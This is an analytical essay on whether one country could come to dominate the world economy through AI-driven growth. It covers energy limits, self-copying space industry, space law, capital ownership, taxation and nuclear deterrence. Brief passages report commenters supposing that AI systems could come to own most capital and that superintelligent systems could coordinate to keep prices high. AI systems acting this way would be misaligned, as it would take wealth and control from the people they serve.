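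Efficient computers would not make the whole economy equally efficient. Suppose half of an economy's energy runs computers and the other half makes physical goods. If computers became 1,000 times as efficient and factories twice as efficient, producing the same mix of output would take 0.5/1,000 + 0.5/2, or about a quarter of the energy. Each unit of energy could then produce four times as much output, which would raise the American solar ceiling from about 120-fold growth to nearly 500-fold (own calculation). That would allow the 392-fold growth required when b is 1, but not the 5,750-fold growth required when b is 0.5.

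An economy could also shift towards things that need little energy, such as software, entertainment and scientific discoveries. Output per unit of energy, measured at today's prices, could then grow far more than fourfold. But abundant software would become cheap, and people would spend more of their income on whatever remained scarce, as in the bottleneck models. If a country cannot build many more robots or weapons, better software also adds less to its power than one might expect from its GDP.

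### When the leader reaches its ceiling first

The United States could produce more than half of the world's output well before it ran out of land. At market exchange rates, its output would have to rise 2.9-fold relative to everyone else's to reach half, and 289-fold to reach 99%. If it grew 120-fold while every other economy stood still, its share would be just under 98% (own calculation). To go higher, it would have to get more output from each unit of energy or generate more energy than its land could supply from sunlight.

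Forethought expects other countries to catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing. To catch up fully, though, a country would need as much usable land as the leader.

Once every country had filled its territory and used the same technology, each country's share of output would depend on its usable land and sunlight, however early it had started. The United States would produce about 6% of the world's output, much less than its share today. Together with the European Union, Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain, it would produce about a fifth. To keep more than half by itself, it would permanently need at least 15 times as much output per square kilometre as the rest of the world (own calculations).

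This final division could be a long way off. Much of the world still lacks reliable electricity, and some countries may never automate fully or cover their land with solar panels. A leading country could also rent land abroad, although the output would then count towards another country's GDP.

An early start would matter most for resources that borders do not already divide. The United States has rights over a sea zone of about 11 million square kilometres, more than its land area, where floating panels could roughly double the maximum solar power it could generate. The high seas, which lie beyond all such zones, cover nearly half of the Earth's surface. No country can legally claim them, but the first to build there on a large scale might be hard to remove. Borders do not divide the planet's capacity to shed heat either. If a leading country used most of it first, later countries would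 have to choose between growing less and making the Earth hotter. Energy beyond the Earth is a far larger unclaimed resource.

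## Industry in space as a way past the limits of territory

The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion watts, and the Earth catches less than half a billionth of it (own calculation). Davidson separately argues in his essay for Forethought that a country with a temporary lead could take resources that nobody owns yet, such as the high seas, patents and above all sunlight in space. If it controlled nearly all the energy in the solar system, he argues, its land area on Earth would hardly matter.

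Solar panels on American land could support roughly 120-fold growth in the country's energy use. Collectors around the Sun that turned a third of its light into electricity could support 40-trillion-fold growth. That would be more than enough even with a feedback exponent b of 0.2, when a leader that starts 1.25 times as large as its rival must grow 39 million-fold to become 99 times the rival's size (own calculations).

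Most of this industry would have to stay in space, because energy beamed to Earth would heat the planet. What it produces could still count towards a country's output, because national accounts generally credit a satellite's production to the country of the company that runs it.

### Keeping a lead and enlarging it

Davidson claims, more modestly, that space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the United States has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. If everyone stays on Earth, other countries eventually catch up, and the American share of output falls towards 6%, its share of the world's land. But if the United States takes 90% of the resources in space while it is ahead, it keeps them after others catch up.

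Industry in space could give one country most of the total energy even if space supplied only a few times as much as the Earth. A country with 6% of the energy on Earth and 90% of the energy in space would have more than half of the total once space supplied more than 1.1 times as much as the Earth. If it had 60% of the energy in space, space would have to supply more than 4.4 times as much (own calculations).

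The lead becomes permanent only if little is left for others to take. If the leader used a thousandth of the Sun's output and then stopped growing, a rival could match it using the remaining sunlight. To stay ahead, the leader would have to keep growing until the resources ran out, or stop others from using the rest. Growing from the 6,000 terawatts that all the Earth's land could yield to a third of the Sun's output takes about 34 doublings (own calculation).

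Davidson more boldly suggests that space could also enlarge the lead, but he leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system. By default he expects such a country to get about 60%, especially if others saw that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. But it might get more if it could convincingly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, or if being first brought a large advantage.

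### How much would a 60% country get?

A simple formula shows how strong that advantage would have to be. If a country has a share s of world output and all the others act together, let it capture

s^m / (s^m + (1−s)^m)

of the new resources. Economists use formulas of this kind for contests such as lobbying. Applying it to space is an illustration made here, and nobody has estimated m, which measures how far the contest favours the larger side. In terms of odds, the captured odds are the country's present odds raised to the power m.

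| Share of world output | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 | m needed to capture 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37% | 25% | 10% | 0.4% | Impossible |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 11.3 |
| 75% | 63% | 75% | 90% | 99.6% | 4.2 |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 98.8% | Over 99.9% | 2.1 |

A country with 60% of world output captures 90% only when m is about 5.4. A country with 25% captures less as m rises if the other countries act as one bloc, because the bloc is larger. If it instead faced fifteen separate rivals with 5% each, it would capture 62.5% at m = 2 (own calculations).

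If all the equipment had to come from Earth, a country's share would depend on how much it could build and launch, so m would probably be around 1, or higher if large launch programmes were much cheaper per tonne. The ability to shut others out would raise m further, and early resistance from rivals would lower it.

If a few tonnes of self-copying equipment could grow into a large industry, a medium-sized country could afford to start one. The size of its economy at home would then matter little, so m would be low. The date on which each country started would matter a great deal, but the formula leaves out timing. One can add it by multiplying the captured odds by a factor h for the head start. With m at 1, a country with a 60% share would need an h of 6 to capture 90% and 66 to capture 99% (own calculations).

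### Growing an industry from a few tonnes

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models how such an industry could start on the Moon. An earlier NASA study described a hypothetical factory of about 100 tonnes that could copy itself. Metzger and colleagues propose sending a smaller set of machines that cannot copy themselves, and developing the industry in stages until it can.

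The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes diggers, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers, a machine that makes solar cells, and robots operated from Earth. The second generation that it builds is worse, because the crude metals mean the machines have to be 2.5 times as heavy. Later generations make better materials and a growing share of their own electronics, reaching 90% in the third generation and 100% in the sixth, when the industry needs nothing from Earth.

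Metzger and colleagues estimate that the process would take about 20 years and require landing 12 tonnes on the Moon, and would end with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. Landing 41 tonnes and manufacturing at full speed would produce up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. They then assume that the industry triples every year and spreads to the asteroids. Its energy use would pass that of the United States after 11 years and reach a million times the American level 12 years later.

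They warn that the first nation to control such an industry would have a "perpetual lead" in industrial power. Tripling every year makes even a short head start valuable. If two countries began with the same equipment a year apart, the first country's industry would stay three times as large as the second's, and it would hold 75% of the resources when they ran out. With a two-year head start it would hold 90%, and with just over four years 99%. A country that began with 60% of the equipment would need a head start of about 20 months to reach 90% (own calculations). A delay of that length could therefore have the same effect as an m of 5.4.

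Differences in growth rate also matter, because the expansion involves so many doublings. Growing from one square kilometre of collectors near Mercury to enough to capture a third of the Sun's output takes about 55 doublings. If two countries started with the same collector area and one's machines multiplied 10% faster, the slower country would complete only 50 doublings in that time, and the faster one would have 97% of their combined collector area (own calculations). However, the slower country would have decades to copy the better design.

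Metzger and colleagues built their model in a spreadsheet and call their assessment very rough. It leaves out the cost of developing the machines and paying people to operate them from Earth. It also assumes printers several times faster than the commercial ones of the time. At the commercial printers' speed, each generation would take as long as ten years instead of two. If the solar panels worked 40% of the time instead of 70%, growth would fall more than tenfold. A later paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), also expects the process to take several decades.

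AI that could do all human work would remove the need for human operators and probably shorten development. Chips look like the hardest part. If lunar industry could not make its own chips, the mass launched from Earth would have to grow exponentially along with it. In Metzger and colleagues' scenario, robots build chip-printing machines on the Moon by the fourth generation. The machines could be much simpler than ASML's, but even old chip-printing technology needs very pure materials and many specialised parts.

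### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) looks at the far end of this process, a swarm of collectors that surrounds the Sun and captures much of its light (a Dyson swarm). The paper is mainly about whether a civilisation could spread to other galaxies using energy from the swarm.

The material for the solar collectors would come from Mercury. At first, one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet would power machines that dig up rock and launch it into space, where factories would turn half of it into collectors. These would send energy back to Mercury, which would speed up the digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material and that each batch takes five years to become working collectors. Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

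The five-year delay accounts for nearly all of that time. A collector near Mercury would gather enough energy to lift its own replacement in under three days, so power grows several hundredfold in each five-year cycle (own calculations). Faster factories would therefore shorten the schedule a lot.

Heat is a serious objection to dismantling Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling the planet's core, but the surface would overheat too. If the nine tenths of the energy not used for lifting turned into heat on Mercury during the last four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Even a hundredth of that heat would boil iron (own calculations). Most of the processing would have to happen elsewhere, or the work would have to be much slower.

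A country would not need a whole planet to dominate the world economy. About two million square kilometres of solar collectors near Mercury's orbit could match the 6,000 terawatts available from all the Earth's land. At the thickness Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the collectors would weigh about 8 billion tonnes, roughly four years of present world steel production (own calculations). That is a huge project by current standards, but asteroids could supply the material.

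### Who can reach space in 2026

The United States has a far larger share of space launches than of world output, mainly because of SpaceX. Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026) reports that the company carried 2,330 tonnes to orbit in 2025, 81% of the world total. That is more than China has launched in its history. From January to 14 November 2026, SpaceX carried 1,683 tonnes, about 77% of the world total (own calculation).

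The lead is smaller by other measures. American companies made 193 orbital launches in 2025, or 59% of the total, compared with China's 93, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. SpaceX launched 67% of the mass in the second quarter of 2026, while the next-largest launcher, probably China's state-owned CASC, launched 12%, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026). Much of SpaceX's cargo is its own Starlink internet satellites. Without them, its share in 2025 would have been 41% (own calculation from Kadoa's figures).

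Launching has become much cheaper. NASA's historical average was about $18,500 per kilogram, and SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket brought the cost down to about $1,400, according to SpaceX's 2026 securities filing, cited in Contrary Research's *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market*. The next large drop depends on Starship, a rocket designed to be fully reusable. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates a cost of $93 per kilogram if each Starship flies ten times and $51 if it flies 25 times. Fuel and ground operations would keep the cost from falling below about $13 per kilogram.

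Starship's fourteenth flight put about 52 tonnes of payload into orbit, according to Eastmoney's *全球民商火箭位次出炉* (2026). Forethought thinks competitors are three to five years behind on key milestones. China's Long March 9, which is meant to carry 150 tonnes, should first fly between 2030 and 2033.

However, if Metzger and colleagues are right about the mass required, this lead in launching would not stop others from starting. They assume that each kilogram landed on the Moon requires four in low Earth orbit, so landing 12 tonnes would require 48 tonnes in orbit. Launching that much at $1,500 per kilogram would cost $72 million (own calculation). Starship's fourteenth flight carried more than 48 tonnes, and so did CASC's rockets in a single quarter. A lunar lander and the machines would cost far more than the launch, but several countries could pay for them.

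### Computing in orbit

Computing is the closest thing to a new industry in space. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for satellites carrying its AI chips. SpaceX applied in early 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation already has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit.

The attraction of orbit is nearly constant sunlight, which gives a solar panel three to five times as much energy as at a good site on Earth. Forethought compared the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years. A data centre connected to the grid on Earth would cost $37.6 billion. One in orbit would cost $48.2 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100, and $30.3 billion at $50. Nobody could replace broken chips in orbit, so Forethought assumes that a data centre there would lose 9% of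 its computing power a year.

Even at the lowest figure, the saving is only 19%, because the chips alone cost $25.6 billion in every case. Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but finds it credible that orbit could hold most new capacity during the 2030s, assuming AI has not transformed the economy by then.

With orbital data centres, a leading country would still be bound by the limits of the Earth, because it would need chips from the same factories in Taiwan and rockets to carry up every kilogram. In Forethought's slower scenario, about 1,100 launches put 4 gigawatts in orbit. At that ratio, matching the 366 terawatts that American land could yield would take around 100 million launches (own calculation). Growth on that scale needs machines made in space from material found there.

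Work on industry in space is at a very early stage. The Belfer Center's *New Space Race* describes competition between the United States and China to reach the Moon's south pole, which probably has a lot of water ice. The lunar industry that Metzger and colleagues propose would need this ice as a source of hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen. When they proposed it, their team and its collaborators had tested lunar chemical plants only on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii.

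### Rivals who start late, and how to stop them

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that being first would matter a great deal. In its model, the first country's collectors cover about 80 times their original area four years after the feedback begins. If that country had invested $500 million, a rival starting then would need $40 billion to catch up, which a large government could still afford. After eight years at the same pace, the cost would be $3.2 trillion (own calculation). Rivals would therefore have several years to respond, but probably not a decade.

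Other countries might not notice in time. The post suggests that a company could pass off a growing swarm as an asteroid mine, but gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and then only briefly. One commenter objected that an effort larger than the Apollo programme would be hard to hide. Another argued that if the technology for self-copying factories existed, every country that had it would be racing to expand, so nobody would wait a year to start. The second objection seems right for countries with similar technology, but a country whose AI could not yet run such a factory would be unable to join the race, so the question is again how long the leader's head start on Earth lasts.

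In the same discussion, Davidson guessed that Earth had enough room for growth that a country could become dominant without going to space. This is plausible if b is close to 1, but if the feedback is weaker, limits on energy make it much less likely, and space matters more than he suggests.

A leader could also try to block others, for example by filling the orbits around the Earth with debris. But Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* finds that better shielding could protect rockets with a manageable increase in weight. It leaves open whether better methods exist, such as shooting rockets down soon after launch. That would be an attack, though, and Davidson asked whether a country could dominate without attacking others. A leader could also shade other countries' solar collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun. Those countries could respond by moving theirs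 closer still, until the collectors became too hot to work.

### Would space law restrain a leader?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or by any other means. It also gives all countries the right to explore and use space, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do there. So neither the United States nor an American company acting on its behalf could declare an asteroid American territory.

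The treaty is much less clear about extracted material. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles first signed by the United States and seven other countries in 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should coordinate with that country to avoid interference. A rival could reasonably worry that enough safety zones would work like territory.

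Collecting sunlight requires no claim to land. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that every step in building a Dyson swarm is already legal, and notes that the Japanese and American missions that brought back asteroid samples met little protest. Those samples weighed well under a kilogram in total, so they are a weak precedent for taking most of the Sun's output. Other countries could argue that taking so much is appropriation by use, which the Outer Space Treaty bans, but no court could make a powerful country stop, and any member can leave the treaty with one year's notice.

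The right of access is probably a bigger obstacle for a leader than the ban on appropriation. A country could expand faster than others and still claim to be following the rules, but it would plainly be breaking them if it blocked other countries' launches. The law therefore somewhat favors a contest in which countries capture resources in proportion to their efforts, with m near 1, as long as the leader still needs partners who care about the law.

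A stricter agreement could set quotas for sunlight or asteroids. *Global Space Futures 2050* (2023) considers a new treaty between governments unlikely because of relations with China and Russia, but does not rule one out, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several during the Cold War. They did so before either had much to lose in space. Quotas would likewise be easiest to agree on before any country has a space industry that can expand by itself.

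## Output produced in a country and output its people own

National accounts credit a satellite's output to the country of the company that runs it, but a factory's output to the country where it stands, even if the profit goes to owners elsewhere. So a claim that one country will capture the world's output can mean three things. The country might produce the output on its own soil, which GDP measures. Its residents might earn the income, which gross national income (GNI) measures. GNI is GDP plus what residents earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. Or its government might be able to tax, direct or seize the resources, which no standard statistic measures.

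### Owning half the capital abroad

Suppose a leader makes 30% of the world's output, and its residents own all the capital at home and half the capital everywhere else. Their share of world income is then

s + (1 − s) × k × o × (1 − t)

where s is the leader's share of world output, k is the part of income that goes to capital instead of workers, o is the fraction of foreign capital that the leader's residents own, and t is the rate at which other countries tax the profits. If capital earns 60% of income and nobody taxes it, the residents receive 30% + 70% × 0.6 × 0.5, or 51% of the world's income. The table varies the assumptions (own calculations).

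| Capital's share of income | Leader's income share, no tax abroad | Leader's income share, 30% tax abroad | Foreign capital needed for half of world income, no tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 42% | 39% | 82% |
| 60% | 51% | 45% | 48% |
| 100% | 65% | 54.5% | 29% |

A country that produced well under half of the world's output could therefore earn more than half of the world's income, but only if capital earned a much larger share of income than it does today. Reaching 99% this way would be far harder, because foreign workers would still earn wages. If capital earned 60% of world income, the leader's residents would receive only 72% of that income even if they owned all of the world's capital.

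Foreigners usually own some of the leader's capital too. If foreigners owned 15% of that capital in the 60% case, the leader's share of world income would fall from 51% to about 48% (own calculation).

### Ireland's GDP and Britain's foreign investments

Ireland shows how far output and income can diverge. Its statistics office, the CSO, puts GDP in 2025 at €602.4 billion. GNI was €430.0 billion, or 71% of GDP, mainly because foreign multinationals took their profits out of the country. The CSO also publishes a modified GNI, which was €334.0 billion, or 55.4% of GDP. It removes some other distortions, such as the profits of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland on paper.

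The difference is even larger for growth. Irish GDP rose by €40.5 billion in 2025, before adjusting for inflation, while GNI rose by €1.6 billion, so about 96% of the extra output brought no extra income to Irish residents (own calculation). Modified GNI, however, grew by 4.7% in real terms, compared with 8.0% for GDP.

Some of this output is Irish only in a legal sense. A company can transfer a patent to an Irish subsidiary, and the profits from using it elsewhere may then count as Irish production. AI models would be at least as easy to transfer. An American company could develop a model in California, run it in Texas and still add to Irish GDP, so a leader in AI might produce more than its own GDP suggests. GNI corrects for most of this, because the subsidiary's profits count as income of its American parent.

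Britain before the First World War was in the opposite position. In 1913 it produced a little over 8% of world output by Maddison's figures, and historians usually put its net income from abroad at somewhat under a tenth of its own output. Adding that income raises its share of the world total by less than one percentage point. Britain was the largest foreign investor of its time, but if capital earned 35% of income in other countries, the British owned only 2% to 3% of the capital there, far less than half (own calculation, which is rough because the two sources value output differently). Britain then sold much of its foreign investment to pay for two world wars.

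### American companies' share of world profits

The strongest case that GDP understates a country's economic power comes from the United States. Starrs, in *American Economic Power Hasn't Declined—It Globalized!* (2013), studied the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. In 2012, when the United States produced 22% of world GDP, American companies earned the largest share of profits in 18 of 25 sectors. Their share was 74% in computer hardware and software and 84% in healthcare equipment.

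His example is the iPhone. The Taiwanese company Hon Hai assembled iPhones in China, so the assembly added to Chinese GDP. But Apple, which owned the design and the brand, made a profit of $33 billion in 2011, almost thirteen times Hon Hai's. An AI company that designed robots for other people's factories might be in a position similar to Apple's.

Although American companies lead in many sectors, they earned only about a third of the total profits across the sectors in Starrs' table in 2012, down from about 41% in 2006 (own calculation). Large sectors such as banking and oil account for much of the fall. *No end in sight for global capitalism*, by Starrs and Wade, claims that American dominance is virtually insurmountable for the foreseeable future. The decline in profit share counts against that claim, although the AI boom may well have raised the American share since 2012.

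These profits need two corrections before they can be counted as American income. The first is for who owns the shares. Americans owned on average 86% of the shares of the 20 largest American companies, so a third of world profits would shrink to about 28%. But Americans also owned shares in foreign companies, often more than 20% of the shares of the largest European ones. Overall, Starrs finds that American firms held 46% of the shares in the world's 500 largest companies. This probably overstates what Americans themselves owned, because American fund managers also invest money for foreign clients.

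The second correction is for profit shifting, which matters less here than for GDP because a company's worldwide profits include those of its subsidiaries in tax havens. But profits can still be credited to the wrong country when the parent company itself registers abroad. In Starrs' table, Bermuda has 8% of the profits of the world's conglomerates in 2006, which presumably reflects tax law more than business activity there.

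Even after these corrections, company profits change the American share of world income very little. The 2,000 companies together earned about $2.8 trillion in 2012, or roughly 4% of world output. If Americans earned a third of that instead of 22%, the difference was about 0.4% of world output (own calculations). American GNI and GDP also differ by only around 1%, because foreigners earn nearly as much in the United States as Americans earn abroad. Ownership would matter much more only if capital received a much larger share of all income.

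### If capital earns nearly everything

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that full automation would push capital's share of income towards 100%. In rich countries, that share has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. Machines have needed people to operate them, so each additional machine per worker was worth less than the last, while workers became more valuable. Robots that could do the work themselves would stay useful as their numbers grew, so more of the income would go to their owners.

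Poor countries would then lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines and methods with workers who are not yet very productive. Trammell and Patel expect countries' incomes per person to remain roughly in proportion to the capital each started with. Natural resources would help some countries, but only about 5% of world income goes to resource owners. Foreigners also own much of the natural resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

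In such a world, ownership could become more concentrated even if every country's GDP grew at the same rate. People who save more of their income would own an ever larger share of capital. Suppose capital returns 20% a year, and the leading country's residents reinvest three quarters of their returns while everyone else reinvests half. The residents' wealth then grows by 15% a year and everyone else's by 10%. If the residents started with 30% of the world's capital, they would own half after about 19 years and 99% after about 122 (own calculations).

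It isn't clear why the big savers would all live in one country, though. Trammell and Patel's argument is mainly about rich people, who tend to save more and have access to better investments. They point out that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, when ordinary Americans saving for retirement could not. If wealth concentrates in this way, a small group of people from many countries could own most of the world's capital.

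AI-driven growth could also leave most people in the leading country with very little. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and 42% of Americans own none. National income could therefore rise enormously while most residents depended on taxes and transfers for their share.

The argument assumes that people keep control of their property. One commenter on the essay expected AI systems to end up owning most capital, because new kinds of capital would appear quickly and AI systems would understand them better than human investors. If so, the nationality of the original shareholders would soon stop mattering.

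### Could AI companies buy up the rest of the world's capital?

Davidson raises the possibility that American AI companies might gradually buy most of the world's factories and machines. If the world's physical capital is worth roughly $400 trillion, the figure he used for the single company, and is spread in proportion to output, a country that makes 30% of world output would need $140 trillion to buy half of the capital outside its borders. At $1 trillion a year, this would take 140 years even if no one built anything new (own calculation).

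A booming AI company could pay for factories with its own shares instead of cash. But the sellers would then own part of the AI company, and the two sides would only have exchanged assets of equal value. The leader's residents would gain only if the factories later turned out to be worth more than the shares. Factory owners who expected AI to make their machines much more productive would ask for a higher price from the start.

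Building new capital abroad would probably be easier than buying existing capital. In an economy that doubles every year, factories built in the last three years make up seven eighths of all factories, so whoever finances the new ones soon owns most of the total.

### Can the host country tax the profits?

Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, in which case other governments could tax much of the world's output. He argues that even if American companies owned the factories in Germany, the factories' output would count as German GDP and the German government could tax it.

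Ireland's government cannot stop most of the multinationals' profits from leaving the country, but it taxes them first. *Multinational investment a roaring success but Ireland needs stronger domestic performance* (McNamara, 2026) describes a tax base that relies increasingly on a few large companies.

Kokotajlo answered with a colonial analogy. Europeans also built factories, mines, plantations and railways on African, American and Indian soil, often through peaceful trade, and neither the location nor competition between European companies and nations stopped them from taking most of the gains. He expected competing AI companies to be no more generous, since superintelligent systems would be good at coordinating to keep prices high.

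Davidson called the analogy chilling but said he was setting aside manipulation and military force. Force is the important difference between the two cases. Ireland can tax American companies because they accept its laws, whereas the East India Company used its army to win the right to collect Bengal's taxes itself. The analogy is a good warning about what a much stronger country might do, but it doesn't show that a country could take most of the gains while respecting other governments' authority.

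Kokotajlo also doubted that tax revenue would buy Germany much of a share in space. Davidson replied that anyone with money could buy AI and advanced machines and use them to expand into space themselves. Kokotajlo answered that the company with the best AI would keep it, sell the second-best, and refuse to sell anything that could help others compete for resources in space. Germany could then be very rich and still unable to buy what it needed to compete for those resources. Kokotajlo's answer requires a single seller far ahead of the rest, so Davidson's point holds if several companies sell similar AI.

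Germany could also lose tax revenue if the factories go elsewhere. Trammell and Patel argue that automation will make capital more mobile, because robot factories will not need to be near skilled workers or anyone else. Investors can also shift capital without moving existing machines, by reinvesting their returns in a country with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year and they reinvest all of it there, that country will have twice as much capital as the higher-tax country in around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes less than a year.

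Once new factories outnumbered the existing ones, a 30% tax might be hard to keep unless many countries agreed on it. If countries all cut their rates to attract factories, the leader's share in the earlier example would rise back from 45% towards 51%.

Trammell and Patel suggest that a country could even outgrow the rest of the world by attracting the most capital. It would be like a much larger Ireland, with most of the world's output produced on its soil and much of the income going to foreigners. But its government would have considerable power over those foreigners, because it could raise taxes once their factories were built or seize the factories in a war. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion in reserves that Russia's central bank held abroad. For military purposes, then, a factory's location probably matters more than its owners' nationality.

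### Nuclear weapons and the limits of economic size

A government that controlled nearly all of the world's output might still be unable to make other countries obey, as Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in an exchange with Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. The American share of the two countries' combined output is 94% in the comparison with Russia and 99.9% in the comparison with North Korea (own calculation).

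Before nuclear weapons, a country needed a large economy to defend itself, because its forces had to match the attacker's. Now it needs only a secure second strike, which means that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), Winter-Levy said that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on who is stronger than on who is willing to take more risk. A much richer country can still win on smaller matters, but it runs a serious risk of nuclear war if it threatens a rival's territory or the survival of its government.

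Davidson accepted that his essay should have dealt with this and gave two replies. First, he said the leading country could control the long-run future without defeating anyone. If it took nearly all the resources in space, Russia and North Korea could remain independent and still own a negligible share of humanity's resources. Another commenter added that a leading country with most of its industry and many of its people in space would have less to fear from a nuclear attack on Earth. Second, Davidson said that such a large economic lead would probably bring a technological lead big enough to remove a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, though he called this more speculative.

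Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to do that in the same interview. A country could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. They think each would be very hard, even with advanced AI. To destroy a rival's submarines, for instance, a country would have to find them all at once in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one would be a disaster. Rivals could also respond with decoys, jamming and quieter submarines. And a president would have to trust that an AI system had found everything, with no way to test it beforehand.

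Much of this depends on rivals having time to respond, and Lalwani conceded that very fast AI progress could change the situation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the more pessimistic view that nuclear weapons only give countries more time, and that those without comparable AI could not strengthen their forces fast enough to make use of that time.

The cost of defeating nuclear deterrence also gives Davidson's second reply some support. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that deterrence has lasted because defeating it, though physically possible, was too expensive. If a rival spends 5% of its output on nuclear missiles, and the leader has to spend $20 to counter each dollar of that, the leader must spend as much as the rival's entire output. For a leader with 60% of world output facing a rival with the other 40%, this is two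 thirds of everything the leader produces. For a leader with 99%, it is about 1% (own calculation with invented costs). A country with a very large share of world output could therefore afford what no country can pay for now, although money alone would not guarantee that it found every submarine.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so Winter-Levy's objection applies to the others only if a nuclear power is willing to defend them. For the nine, the main problem with Davidson's second reply is that it abandons his premise that a country could come to dominate the world without aggression. Destroying another country's arsenal is an act of war. Missile defence is the one method the leading country could pursue without attacking anyone, but a rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to act before the system was finished.
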